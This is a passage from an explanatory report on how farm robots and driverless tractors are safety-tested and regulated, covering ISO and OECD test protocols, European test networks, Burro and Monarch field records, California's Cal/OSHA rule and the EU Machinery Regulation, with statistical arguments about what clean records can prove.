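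The tests cover only some of the 18 reasons for missed or late detection that ISO lists. ARPA 2 covers fog and rain and, according to Sanchez Vargas and Berducat, darkness. ARPA 4 includes crop rows. None of the published descriptions mentions a run into low sun, a dirty sensor or a hole in the ground, all of which a field robot is likely to encounter in its first month. A dirty sensor would be especially easy to add, since testers could spread a measured amount of mud on it and repeat the run.

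### Missing results and a common OECD protocol

Detection rates and stopping distances from these tests do not appear to be public for any commercial machine. In France, the reports on ARPA 1, 3 and 4 belong exclusively to the customer. INRAE demonstrated the protocols on its own prototype at Montoldre in September 2023, but its *Guide des démonstrations* (2023) gives no results. Konya and Kikuchi describe NARO's criteria and the hazards from the earlier field trials, but not how machines performed in the tests.

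Confidentiality probably encourages manufacturers to test robots before they are finished, when the results are most useful to them. But it also prevents outsiders from knowing how many machines fail or why. If almost every machine passes, the test may be too easy to tell good machines from bad ones, as happened with the robot-arm simulator Libero. Publishing anonymous totals would show whether this is the case without exposing any company.

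The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is working on a common procedure. Since 1959 it has run voluntary test codes for tractors, under which member countries recognise each other's results. Türkiye now chairs its working group on autonomous machines, and Japan and France, the two countries with their own protocols, are vice-chairs. In December 2025, the group's task was still to explore whether a common test code was feasible, according to the OECD's *Tractor Codes Sub-Working Groups* (2025).

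By April 2026, the group's stated aim was more specific. In *Agricultural Robots with Safety Issues*, its chair, Silleli (2026), wrote that the group's tasks include drafting a common code of minimum requirements for tractors and aligning the work with Part 4 of ISO 18497. The tests are to be voluntary, and manufacturers should not have to repeat them in each country.

Silleli presented two draft tests that closely resemble NARO's. The first checks that the tractor stays inside its boundary while working with its implement at the highest permitted speed, in an open field large enough for at least ten turns. In the second, testers place an obstacle in the hazard zone of a stationary tractor, which must not move off when it receives the command to start.

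The starting test is optional in Japan, and making it part of an international code would be a clear improvement. Konya and Kikuchi list a machine starting up near people as a hazardous situation. For example, the farmer may have just attached an implement and still be standing behind it. The test is also quick to repeat, because nobody has to drive the tractor back to the start after each run. Testers could do 59 runs in a morning and move the obstacle each time.

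For moving tractors, the group still has to choose between the Japanese seated obstacle and the French child dummy, or require both. It also has to decide how many runs count as a pass. If each certificate listed the number of runs and misses for every posture and the friction of the ground, a buyer could tell whether a machine passed with five clean runs on dry paving or 59 on wet soil.

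## The European network of farm-robot test sites

The European network agrifoodTEF (TEF stands for "testing and experimentation facility") tests AI and robots for farming and food production. Since 2023, small robot makers have been able to use, free or at a reduced price, test equipment that few of them own, such as a laser tracker, a fog chamber or a heated dummy of a child. The Danish Technological Institute's *AgrifoodTEF* mentions three sister networks, which cover manufacturing, healthcare and smart cities.

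### Partners, money and the end of 2027

Published counts of the network's partners range from 22 to 37, mainly because the network has grown. The grant application, the Digital Europe Programme's *Application Form Technical Description (Part B)* (2022), lists 22 partners in eight countries. Guy, Gautier and Contreras (2024), in *AgrifoodTEF's pioneering EU service provider from research to industry*, count 36 in nine countries. Two undated pages give 29 and 34. The most recent dated figure, from November 2026, is 37 organisations in ten countries. It comes from *Un robot que combat els fongs dels cultius sense fungicides* (2026) by Agrotecnio, a Catalan research centre that is one of the 37.

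AgrifoodTEF lists sites in nine countries: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Denmark and Spain joined after the application. Germany was supposed to host one of the four largest sites but is not on the list.

The application budgets €10 million for each of the four main sites and €5 million for each of four smaller ones, which matches the €60 million total that Agrotecnio reports for 2023 to 2027. The EU pays half, and national funds pay the rest. In Sweden, the innovation agency Vinnova pays the national half, and small and medium-sized firms test for free, according to *Test your innovations in AI and robotics for agriculture* by RISE, the research institute that coordinates the Swedish site. Across the network, such firms can get discounts of up to 100%.

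The full prices will matter when this funding ends. The application lists minimum invoices of €5,000 to €73,000 for physical tests, €1,500 to €121,000 for digital tests, and €12,000 to €125,000 for work on conformity, ethics and law. A company would therefore pay at least €18,500 for the cheapest service of each kind and at least €319,000 for the most expensive of each, which few start-ups could afford.

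The partners planned to reduce the discounts gradually, earn money from test data as well as from tests, and move to a new organisation in the last six months of the project. They rated the risk of not becoming self-supporting as medium, which may be optimistic. Their target of more than 1,000 services puts the budget at up to €60,000 per service, although part of it buys equipment that will outlast the project. About a year before the project's end, small firms could still get a 100% discount, so the network has had little chance to learn how many of them would pay the full price.

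### One robot's route through the sites

Suppose the company that makes the carrot robot applies. It describes the robot, its use and its market, and the network finds suitable experts and sites. Together they draw up a test plan, carry it out in controlled and real surroundings, and the company receives an independent report. The plan might look like this:

| Question about the carrot robot | Where to test it | Method |
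|---|---|---|
| Has the company overlooked a hazard? | RISE, Sweden | Review of the risk assessment |
| Does the software react correctly to obstacles and the emergency stop? | AstaZero, Sweden | Simulation |
| Does the real robot stop for a child dummy? | AgroTechnoPôle, France | One of the ARPA tests |
| Does it keep to its rows on a slope and in changing light? | Danish Technological Institute | Trial in a real field |
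| Does it work in a crop in the Swedish climate? | Uppsala testbed, Sweden | Trial in a real field |

AstaZero is a test track for driverless vehicles outside the Swedish city of Borås. AgrifoodTEF's *Simulation-based Testing for Automated Agricultural Machines* describes how its engineers would write scenarios for the customer's machine, including failures of obstacle detection and attempts to cross a virtual fence. They can do this remotely, so the machine can stay in the customer's workshop.

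One purpose of the service is to extend a machine's operating domain. The page gives the example of a tractor in early commercial use that can work in only a few conditions. A wider domain is valuable to the manufacturer, but using simulation to extend it is risky because the company has the least field data for the new conditions. The company should also check whether the virtual camera can miss a person, because the simulated sensors in AstaZero's EVIDENT project for cars could not miss one.

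The physical tests can then focus on what the simulation leaves out. At Montoldre, AgroTechnoPôle's laser tracker records the robot's path and speed as it approaches the dummy. In Denmark, testers can measure how accurately the robot steers, how well it repeats a task, and how it performs on slopes and in different weather and light. They also offer safety tests based on Part 4 of ISO 18497, according to the Danish Technological Institute's *Test of autonomous mobile robots for crop production*.

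If the robot stops 30 centimetres later on the track than in the simulation, the engineers should correct the simulation and repeat the runs that the robot only just passed. That would take a second round at AstaZero, which the company should plan for from the start.

The network suggests showing the final report to customers, partners and investors, and the Danish institute recommends using its documentation in both technical files and marketing. These uses conflict because a technical file must include every failure and the conditions in which it happened, while an advertisement may quote only one favourable figure. A buyer who has seen only the advertisement should ask for the whole report.

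### Three machines tested through the networks

The public accounts of customers come from the networks and their partners, which have an interest in showing successes. None of the three below gives a detection rate or stopping distance.

AgrifoodTEF's *Autonomous mowing* describes how the Dutch company Eco Clipper worked with Thorsen Teknik and AgriRobot to make its electric mower driverless. RISE assessed the risks, helped define the safety functions and checked the design against the safety standards EN ISO 12100 and EN ISO 25119. The firms then added AI-based obstacle detection and a virtual fence.

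This was mainly design advice. It can prevent expensive mistakes, because moving a sensor is much easier on a drawing than on a finished machine. But it doesn't show how well the new obstacle detection works. The mower can cut up to 7 hectares per hour, which requires 10 km/h with a cutting width of 7 metres or 20 km/h with a width of 3.5 metres. With a reaction time of half a second, it would need about 2 metres to stop at the lower speed on dry ground and 8 metres at the higher speed on wet ground. The published account gives neither the working speed nor the ground conditions, so readers can't tell which figure is closer to the actual stopping distance.

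The second machine is SMAUT Technology's mower for solar parks, airports and industrial estates. Under solar panels, satellite signals are weak or missing, and tall grass can hide obstacles and interfere with the sensors. People and vehicles may also appear without warning. SMAUT went to AI-MATTERS, the sister network for manufacturing, whose Czech site is at the Czech Technical University in Prague. A manufacturing network is a sensible fit because factory robots also have to navigate without satellites.

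CoordinaTEF's *Mowing Robots That Find Their Way Under Solar Panels* reports that the partners trained AI models to recognise obstacles, build maps and work out the mower's position. The control software now combines data from laser scanners, cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The planned result is a prototype that is ready for use and further testing, with an evaluation of its resistance to cyberattacks. (CoordinaTEF is a shared contact point for the four networks.)

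The Prague team both develops and tests the algorithms. This probably makes the work faster, because the people who find a fault can also fix it, but it makes the tests less independent. The testbed was built for industrial production technology, and its director describes it as a "near-real environment" that speeds up later outdoor evaluation. Outdoor evaluation is therefore still necessary, especially for obstacles in tall grass.

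SMAUT's chief executive says that its mowers maintain more than 80,000 hectares a year. If they cut strips 2 metres wide and covered each hectare once, they would travel 400,000 kilometres. A dangerous fault that occurred once in 10,000 kilometres would occur about 40 times a year. A 100-kilometre test would miss that fault 99% of the time, so even an excellent test site can't replace records from the working fleet.

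The third machine, made by the Spanish company Agrikola.AI, treats vegetables with UV-C light to control fungi. In a trial supervised by the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, it was 25% more effective on courgettes than organic fungicides, according to Agrotecnio. All the courgettes reached commercial maturity without symptoms. In further trials with lettuce and onions, its results were similar to those of organic and conventional treatments.

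Agrotecnio describes the robot as a validated innovation, but the published trial validated only its effect on fungi. The Spanish account mentions no test of whether the lamps turn off when someone approaches, as those on the Norwegian strawberry robot do. A farmer who reads that an EU-funded network validated the robot could easily assume that the testers also checked its safety.

The same is true of other customers. The figures that the networks publish are mostly the kind that help to sell the product. AgrifoodTEF's *Autonomous Precision Spraying for Plant Nurseries* describes a laboratory and field evaluation of a spraying robot from Exobotic Technologies, and details how much labour the robot could save at a nursery with 13 kilometres of borders. Futurium's *agrifoodTEF, where Europe tests its AI future* reports that AgroWizard, a computer-vision tool, can measure up to 10,000 trees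 per hour, compared with a few hundred by hand.

### What a test site adds

A test site can measure a robot's position independently of the robot's own estimate. When Oz skidded past its stakes, its log of estimated positions might have looked normal, but a laser tracker would have shown its actual position.

Sites can also create weather conditions such as fog on demand. Otherwise, the carrot robot's developers might have to wait weeks for natural fog to test a new version of their software.

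Machines from different makers can only be compared if they take the same test. AgroTechnoPôle's *Test to evaluate agricultural technologies with integrated AI via AgrifoodTEF* (2023) describes the French tests as controlled and reproducible, which makes them suitable for such comparisons. AstaZero and the Danish institute instead advertise programmes tailored to each customer. A tailored programme is better for finding one robot's weaknesses, but if one company tests in light rain at 3 km/h and another on dry ground at 6 km/h, their reports can't show which robot is safer. A sensible compromise would be to give every robot a short standard test as well as the tailored ones.

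Independent testing is valuable because outsiders are more likely to test what the developers consider unimportant. Naïo's engineers, for example, had used only one easy virtual field until the researchers generated 80 varied ones. At agrifoodTEF, though, the customer directs the project, according to Guy and colleagues. If the carrot robot's maker asks only for tests with standing adults, the laboratory can run those perfectly and still never test the robot with a kneeling worker. The site should at least list in its report any recommended tests that the customer declined.

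The network also offers a range of climates, which could help show whether a result holds elsewhere. A maker could test a robot in southern Spain early in the year and in Sweden later, instead of waiting a full year for another season. In their application, the partners promised common methods with an error analysis to make regional results transferable to all of Europe.

Statistics alone can't achieve this, because someone also has to repeat some of the tests in each region. The partners expected more than 150 customers but aimed for only just over 30 cross-border projects. The only one of the 13 listed risks that they rated high was that sites would concentrate too much on their home markets. Most robots will therefore probably have test results from only one country.

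A test report describes how one machine performed in particular tests, whereas a certificate confirms that a product meets specified requirements. Where European law demands an outside assessment, only a notified body can carry it out. The carrot robot's maker can include the test report in its safety file, but the law may require much more, such as instructions for users and proof that the brakes work when a component fails.

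AstaZero's service page refers to "ISO 18497 compliance", but the standard leaves so much to manufacturers that you can't tell from compliance how often the robot detected a person.

### Who decides whether a failure becomes public

Guy and colleagues contrast agrifoodTEF's services with ordinary research partnerships, in which the partners share the benefits. An agrifoodTEF customer owns the results and decides what to publish. The 2022 application was more open, with the aim of disclosing results as widely as possible for the benefit of rural communities, although it allowed confidentiality agreements where needed.

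Confidentiality encourages companies to test prototypes early, but this argument for it is much weaker once a robot is on sale. A company can keep its failures private and publish a pass, even if the pass was partly luck. A robot with an 80% detection rate, for example, has a 33% chance of passing a five-run test. If its maker takes the test three times, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.33)³ ≈ 0.70.

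A maker could repeat a test until its robot passed, and free tests make this cheaper. The robot would be no better than before, but the maker could probably show buyers a report with no failures. To prevent this, each report could list every earlier attempt at the same test and the software version used.

The network's statistics, as listed in the application, cover the number of services, the number and type of customers, the maturity of the tested products and customer satisfaction, but not the number of failed tests. The application also restricts access to the yearly reports on how customers use the services. Service providers normally measure satisfaction, but a laboratory may get a poor rating for correctly failing a dangerous robot.

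Customers own the test data, which also makes it harder for the network to earn money from it after 2027. Under the application's proposal, owners would keep control of their data and get paid for sharing it. This may work for pictures of weeds, which many developers need to train their software. A company is much less likely to sell recordings of its robot failing to detect a child dummy, although other developers could learn more from them.

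Because public money pays for many of these tests, it would be reasonable to ask companies to publish their final safety results when a robot goes on sale. They could still keep results from development private.

The Danish institute also tests robots for distributors and for buyers who want to check a supplier's claims. A contractor that pays for a test sees any failures it reveals, but may keep the results from competitors. Few individual farmers would pay to test one robot.

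### Public benchmarks in France

The French project Agroboscope plans to build a permanent network of robot test platforms and publish comparisons of robots' performance as open data. It plans to run trials in controlled surroundings, at experimental sites and on working farms. CTIFL, a technical institute for fruit and vegetable growing, leads the project with RobAgri, an association for French agricultural robotics. The project runs from 2026 to 2029 with 29 partners and a budget of €4.9 million, including €3.8 million in aid, according to FreshPlaza's *CTIFL launches Agroboscope project in partnership with Robagri*.

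This would solve part of the problem with private reports. Farmers could compare weeding robots by the same measures, and manufacturers could not leave out poor results. The rules would have to state in advance when a result becomes public. Agroboscope also wants to help improve unfinished products, and manufacturers may stay away if every early failure appears in a national table. Publishing results only for models on sale would be a fair solution.

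The announced indicators are technical, economic and agri-environmental. None is explicitly about safety. The technical indicators could include how well a robot detects people, or they could cover only hectares per hour and steering accuracy. If the benchmark leaves out safety, a robot that rarely stops for possible obstacles could rank above a more cautious one because it covers more ground.

Adding a modest safety test would be practical. Testers would need about 300 hours, or seven to eight working weeks, to show a 95% detection rate for ten robots, with three postures in two kinds of light. Showing 99.9% for every combination would take about seven years on a single track. Testers could therefore use the benchmark to identify robots that often miss people, but not to prove that the best ones are safe enough to work unsupervised.

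RobAgri's role also needs clear rules. The association has more than 95 members from across the industry and aims to speed up the adoption of robots. Its members know the machines and can help design realistic trials, but a company shouldn't be able to influence the publication of its own score.

### Russia's planned proving grounds

Russia's agriculture ministry plans a network of test sites for farm drones and driverless ground machines. Practical work is due to start in 2027, according to *Минсельхоз создаст сеть полигонов для испытания агродронов и беспилотной техники*, a report by the radio station Govorit Moskva that cites the news agency Interfax. The sites will use state machinery-testing stations and the training farms of agricultural universities. The pilot is expected to include eight institutions, from St Petersburg and Kazan to Omsk and the Far East.

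Each site will combine ground machines and drones with computer vision, navigation, communications and AI-based farm management. Testing these together could reveal faults that separate tests miss. For example, a drone might send a driverless tractor an outdated map, or both might lose their radio link at the same time. If all eight institutions agreed on a common set of tests, engineers could also compare how the same machine performs in very different soils and climates.

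The announcement gives no budget, safety tests or pass marks, and it doesn't state who will own the results. State stations could publish results more easily than a service whose customers decide whether to publish, but a ministry that promotes driverless farming may also prefer to announce successes. Settling the publication rules before the first machines arrive in 2027 would help, because no manufacturer would yet have a bad result to keep private.

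## What working fleets reveal, and California's rule on driverless tractors

A company with hundreds of robots at work can find faults too rare to appear during a week at a test site. Burro, a Philadelphia company, makes robots that carry and tow loads for harvest crews. In *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This*, Burro's co-founder and head of engineering, Vibhor Sood (2026), draws on eight years of field data and names sensor interference, reflected satellite signals and changing greenhouses among the problems that simulation had not predicted.

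Reflected satellite signals are easy to overlook in a simulator. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite using the time the signal takes to arrive. A signal that bounces off a metal frame arrives late, so the receiver puts the robot in the wrong place. A simulator that only adds random scatter to the true position does not reproduce this error, because scatter averages out within seconds, while a reflection can shift the position in the same direction for as long as the robot stays beside the frame.

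This is a maker's account of its own product, but a team outside the company reports the same problem. Sivakumar, Gasparino and colleagues (2024) drove cover-crop-planting robots a total of 25 kilometres under the leaves of crops in rows about 75 centimetres apart. They found that reflections made satellite positioning less accurate and dense foliage cluttered the laser scanner's measurements, so their robots steer by camera.

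The fault is therefore real, but simulation can still help with it. Once engineers know about reflections, they can add them to the simulator, just as the Wageningen team could add a blank weed map.

In an earlier essay, *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (The Robot Report, 2026), Sood argues that simulation alone can't solve such problems, however sophisticated it becomes. He recalls a successful demonstration in 2018 that taught the company little about how the robot would do on a rainy November morning when a worker approaches from an unexpected angle. He also writes that customers come to depend on a robot within weeks and are angry when it fails. That dependence matters for safety too, because a crew in a hurry may restart a stopped robot without finding out why it stopped.

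Burro still relies on simulation for new machines. Burro (2026) announced that it had developed and validated the Grande 44's software in a simulator, using field data from its existing fleet. It quoted Sood as saying the robot would be ready for the toughest jobs "on day one", which is hard to reconcile with his essay. The Grande 44 has 44 horsepower and can tow 2.7 tonnes, whereas an older Burro has 5 horsepower and carries about 230 kilograms. Field data from the smaller robot can show what a worker looks like at dusk, but not how the larger one brakes with a loaded trailer on wet grass.

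### What a million hours contain

Burro has deployed more than 750 robots, which have run autonomously for over 1 million hours, according to The Robot Report. *Burro Debuts Grande 44 for Industrial Logistics* gives the distance as over 200,000 miles (320,000 kilometres). The hours and distance are company figures, and together they imply an average speed of about 0.2 miles per hour (0.3 km/h).

At the older Burro's top speed of 5 miles per hour, the fleet would need 40,000 hours to cover the distance. At 2 miles per hour, it would need 100,000. So the robots seem to have stood still for roughly 90% of their operating time or more. An hour of waiting is much weaker evidence about collisions than an hour of driving between pickers. It still counts for something, because waiting to be loaded is part of a carrier's job and a waiting robot can set off towards someone.

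These totals cover robots, hours and miles but not injuries, near misses or times when someone had to step in, so nobody can calculate an accident rate from them. The NMBU opinion piece in Science Norway warns against basing safety on this kind of evidence, which it calls "large operating-hour numbers". A regulator in California had to decide how much weight to give such numbers.

### An operator at the controls

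California's workplace safety code requires every self-propelled farm machine to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls" while it is moving under its own power. The rule dates from about 1960, and its present wording from 1977. Machines that follow a furrow at up to 2 miles per hour are exempt if the operator has a good view and stays within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls. Federal law has no such requirement.

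The seven-member Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board decides on changes to the code, and the state agency Cal/OSHA enforces it and advises the board. In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers petitioned the board to allow driverless machines that farmers use according to the manufacturer's instructions.

*Evaluation of Petition No. 571 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2019) describes how Cal/OSHA asked the association for injury data, places of use and sample instructions. The association replied that none of this existed and no working machine yet met ISO 18497. Stavros Vougioukas, who develops farm robots at the University of California, Davis, told the agency that avoiding workers on foot "is not a solved problem". He doubted that the sensors would reliably protect someone who fainted or stepped out from behind a tree. The board rejected the petition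 in May 2019.

### Monarch's trial in two vineyards

Monarch Tractor, a Californian start-up, then took a different route. It makes a 40-horsepower electric tractor that can work with or without a driver and uses eight cameras to detect people. After 19 months of negotiation, Cal/OSHA gave it a temporary exemption in August 2021 for three tractors at two vineyards, for up to five years. Berg (2022), in *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441*, attaches the conditions, which divide the trial into stages:

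| Stage | Length | Supervision | Needed to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 hours or one year, whichever is later | Trained operator on the tractor | No close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents, and data that satisfy Cal/OSHA |
| 2 | Another 500 hours, with all four seasons covered by the end | Operator on site with live video and a remote stop | The same |
| 3 | The rest of the five years | Operator on site watching the video | Reports every six months |

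The tractor could drive no faster than 5 km/h. It had to sound a warning when it detected someone 5 to 10 metres ahead, brake when someone was 2 to 5 metres away, and stop before anyone came within 7 feet (2.1 metres). Staff had to test these functions every morning.

Other conditions protected the workers but also made the test easier. Everyone in the field wore a high-visibility vest and had training. Nobody was allowed to lie down or wear headphones (except for work calls), and the tractor had to avoid the sloping parts of one vineyard. These precautions are reasonable with an unproven machine, but a clean record under them would apply only to alert adults in bright vests on level ground. It would leave open Vougioukas's question about a worker who faints.

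Cal/OSHA let Monarch count 500 hours that the company had driven between June 2020 and August 2021, and approved the second stage in January 2022. Monarch had already asked for a permanent rule change in its *Petition for Updated Regulations Related to Operation of Agricultural Equipment* (2021), which reports 760 hours "with zero incidents of any kind". Cal/OSHA's evaluation counts 590 hours, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries.

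A tractor can't log a person it fails to detect, so the count of 40,000 detections, more than one a minute, doesn't show how many people were missed. It also doesn't show whether the cameras recorded thousands of encounters or detected the same few workers repeatedly. To find the detection rate, someone has to count the people independently, for example by watching a sample of the video.

The distance is also puzzling. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that Monarch's data covered nearly 3,000 miles. Over 590 hours, that averages about 5 miles per hour, which is above the trial's limit of 3.1. Either most of the hours came before the limit took effect, or the miles may include driving by hand. In both cases, part of the record seems to describe a different kind of work from what the trial was meant to test.

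On 17 February 2022, Cal/OSHA staff visited the trial and found that the workers had been taken out of the field where the tractors were driving. Berg writes that this defeated the trial's purpose, which was to find out whether the tractor avoids people.

Monarch's chief of staff, Jake Winters, later replied that the trial covered spraying and weeding, when no employee would be present anyway. He also said that Cal/OSHA had banned workers from coming within 16 feet (4.9 metres), which made it infeasible to collect meaningful safety data. The original conditions contain no such ban, though the agency may have added one later. Agency staff publicly criticised Monarch for using a test dummy instead. A dummy can't replace months among real workers, but testers know how often it was there, so they can count the misses, which they can't do from the 40,498 detections.

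### How much 590 hours can prove

Suppose that a tractor injures people at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of a clean record over H hours is then e^(−λH). The highest rate that is compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, makes this chance 5%:

e^(−λH) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / H ≈ 3/H.

It is the same reasoning as for repeated runs with a dummy, with hours in place of runs.

| Record without an injury | Hours | Injury rate it can't rule out | Injuries per tractor in a 2,000-hour year |
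|---|---|---|---|
| Monarch, by Cal/OSHA's count | 590 | 1 in 197 hours | 10 |
| Monarch, by its own count | 760 | 1 in 253 hours | 8 |
| Both 500-hour stages, completed perfectly | 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | 6 |
| A larger trial | 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 hours | 0.6 |

The record of Monarch's tractor can't by itself rule out that it would injure ten people a year, though nobody believes it would. Berg was therefore right to call the data too small to show that the tractor is as safe as one with a driver.

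The problem in the third row also applies to Cal/OSHA. Even if both supervised stages had gone perfectly, they would have included far too few hours to settle the matter. The trial could have provided useful information only through its other records, such as stops, close calls and the causes of failures, and collecting those requires people in the field.

A comparison with ordinary tractors requires an injury rate per hour of driving, which the petition doesn't give. It attributes about a third of farm deaths to tractor accidents and says that agriculture has roughly 40% more deaths per 100,000 workers than any other industry. Converting either figure to an hourly rate would require knowing how many hours tractors run. Even so, 10,000 hours without an injury are clearly not enough, because that record is still compatible with 60 injuries a year in a fleet of 100 full-time tractors.

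If ordinary tractors injured someone once every 100,000 hours (an assumed figure), driverless ones would need to run for 300,000 hours without injuring anyone to show that they are no worse. Monarch's three tractors would take 50 years to reach that total, while a fleet of 750 would reach it after 400 hours per tractor.

The comparison should also give separate injury rates for drivers and people on foot, because Cal/OSHA has to protect both groups. Monarch points out in its petition that most tractor deaths come from rollovers, and taking the driver off the tractor prevents drivers from dying this way. This is the best argument for driverless tractors, and spraying without a driver has a similar benefit. But drivers also watch out for people on foot. If a driverless tractor prevented nine injuries to drivers and caused three more among pickers, total injuries would fall even though the pickers'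 work had become more dangerous.

### The vote and the impasse

The board's staff were more sympathetic to Monarch than Cal/OSHA was. In *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*, Kernazitskas (2022) wrote that the rule might be ambiguous for machines controlled from a laptop or phone, and recommended an advisory committee to discuss matters such as benchmarks for detecting people. The board rejected the petition by four votes to three on 16 June 2022 (Precision Farming Dealer, 2022). Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California* reports that several members objected that the trial had not included farmworker unions and labour groups.

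That objection matters in practice because workers know where people crouch, nap or take short cuts, and they may tell a union about a near miss that they wouldn't report to the employer who brought in the tractor. The exemption did allow Cal/OSHA to interview workers in private, but such interviews can happen only if an inspector visits when workers are in the field.

In its decision on the petition, the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board called new rules premature and told its staff to follow the trial. This made one company's experiment the board's main source of evidence. In August 2024, Cal/OSHA dropped its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles in principle, and that November the board ordered an advisory committee to plan data collection. The committee met three times in 2025.

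It found almost no injury data on driverless tractors anywhere, largely because accident statistics don't distinguish them from other tractors. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes the four options that staff then put forward:

- allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields with people
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
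- have Cal/OSHA approve each machine before sale, with prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule for now

Growers and manufacturers called the plan too restrictive. Connie Bowen, an investor in farm technology, argued that young companies would go out of business if they had to wait a year or more for permits before earning any revenue. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau found it absurd that similar machines are already allowed to run without a rider in parks and along roadsides. *California Advocacy*, from the manufacturers' association AEM, reports that the board declined to vote at its November 2025 meeting and told the committee to resume its work. Monarch had laid off 97 workers the day before the meeting.

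The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that at the end of August 2026 the rule was unchanged and the board had given no formal notice of a new one. Monarch's exemption was due to end that month unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

Under Cal/OSHA's current interpretation, driverless machines may work only where no employee is in the danger zone. Six Thorvald robots, the type that the Norwegian group studied, treat a vineyard near Hopland with UV-C light at night while a person in the field controls them. The county's agricultural commissioner considers such night work consistent with Cal/OSHA's interpretation, but the agency hasn't confirmed that it is.

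Michael Miiller, who represents the state's winegrape growers, calls the situation an impasse because unions want data from Californian farms that the rule prevents anyone from collecting. He is largely right. Companies can log as many hours as they like in empty fields, but workers can hardly be injured there, so those hours provide almost no evidence about the danger to them. Companies can still apply for an exemption, but only Monarch has completed the process. The start-up Agtonomy applied in January 2025.

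### Records that could settle the argument

Near misses are more useful than injuries because there are more of them. Suppose a fleet records 12 near misses in 10,000 hours, and 3 in the next 10,000 after a software update. If the update had changed nothing, a split at least that favourable would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The fleet might have no injuries in either period, so injury counts would show no difference.

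This works only if people report near misses. Monarch's conditions define a close call as a person having to move quickly out of the way because the tractor seems about to hit them. That excludes cases where the tractor fails to detect someone kneeling two rows away. Because a single close call would have kept Monarch from the next stage, the company had a strong reason not to find any. A better rule would let a trial continue after a close call is honestly reported and stop it if one is concealed. Automatic recording would also help, and John Shutske and other safety experts recommended "black-box" recording of near misses to the committee.

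Hours also need to be counted separately for each condition. The carrot robot might work 10,000 hours without an injury, of which 6,000 are in empty fields, 3,900 near trained staff and 100 near visitors. The whole record would rule out injury rates above 1 in 3,333 hours, but the hours near visitors would rule out only rates above 1 in 33. Monarch had to report total hours and distance, but not broken down by condition.

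Its conditions covered the causes of failure better. After a close call or unintended contact, the company had to state whether the cause was crops or dust hiding the person, a blocked sensor, poor or overly intense light, a misaligned sensor, the terrain or a computer that reacted too slowly. An engineer can turn each of these into a simulated test or a run with a dummy.

The record should also include human interventions. In stage two, Monarch had to explain emergency stops by field workers or by the tractor itself, and its remote operator had to document any failure of the safety functions. The list of data for stage one doesn't explicitly include times when the onboard operator took over. If that operator braked for a picker the cameras had missed, the hour could still count as injury-free, even though a driverless tractor would have hit the picker.

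Finally, the record has to show which software was running. The conditions required Monarch to report changes to the computer that detects people, including software upgrades. If a fleet's 10,000 clean hours are spread evenly over four versions, the newest has only 2,500, enough to rule out rates above 1 in 833 hours. The older hours are still useful evidence if the update changed only the display, but much weaker evidence if it replaced the program that recognises people.

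## What European law asks for before sale

To sell a farm robot in the European Union, a company needs a safety file, a signed declaration that the robot meets the law, and the CE mark that goes with the declaration. For some machines, the company also needs a certificate from a notified body, an authorised independent assessor. It does not have to record thousands of hours of operation without injury before sale.

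The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Some papers, including the one by Piovaccari and colleagues, give 14 January, the date in the text as first published. A correction listed by IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, changed it to 20 January. After that date, dealers may still sell machines that manufacturers had already placed on the market under the old rules.

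### Requirements for machines without a driver

The 2006 directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. The new regulation adds a category for autonomous mobile machinery, which it defines as mobile machinery with a mode in which all essential safety functions work in its travel and working area "without permanent interaction of an operator". The control system must perform these functions itself, even when someone gives it orders remotely. A robot that depends on a person watching a video feed to notice pedestrians would not meet this definition.

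To protect people, the machine must work in an enclosed zone with guards or protective devices around the edge, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles. The manufacturer decides from its risk assessment whether the machine needs one or both. A virtual fence like the one on the French vineyard robot keeps the machine in but doesn't keep walkers out, so most robots in open fields will need detection devices. The rule covers wild animals only if they endanger people, domestic animals or the machine's safe operation, so a mower that kills a fawn in long grass may still comply.

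The brakes must be safe under all the load, speed, ground and slope conditions that the manufacturer allows, so a manufacturer that permits work on wet 10-degree slopes can't rely on a stopping test on dry, level paving. The instructions must also describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones.

Where relevant, the machine must have a supervisory function that sends information and alerts to a person elsewhere. That person may start or stop the machine or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive, so a weak mobile signal could repeatedly halt the carrot robot. CEMA, the association of European farm machinery makers, describes having a supervisor as a possibility. The regulation allows that reading because it says "where relevant" without explaining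 when supervision is relevant.

### When a manufacturer may assess its own machine

The procedure depends on whether the machine appears in Annex I of the regulation, which has two parts:

| Position in Annex I | Examples | Who assesses the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Not listed | Most machinery | The manufacturer |
| Part B | Protective devices that detect people; logic units for safety functions | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
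| Part A | Self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions | Always a notified body |

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Part A of the annex lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machinery with such systems built in. Oz, whose contact sensors trigger its emergency stop, would be in neither category. The annex doesn't list autonomous machines or farm robots. Piovaccari and colleagues, safety researchers at the University of Bologna, write that autonomous machines with machine learning and AI-based safety systems, "such as UGVs" (unmanned ground vehicles),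 count as high-risk under Part A and need official certification. That is too broad if it means every field robot.

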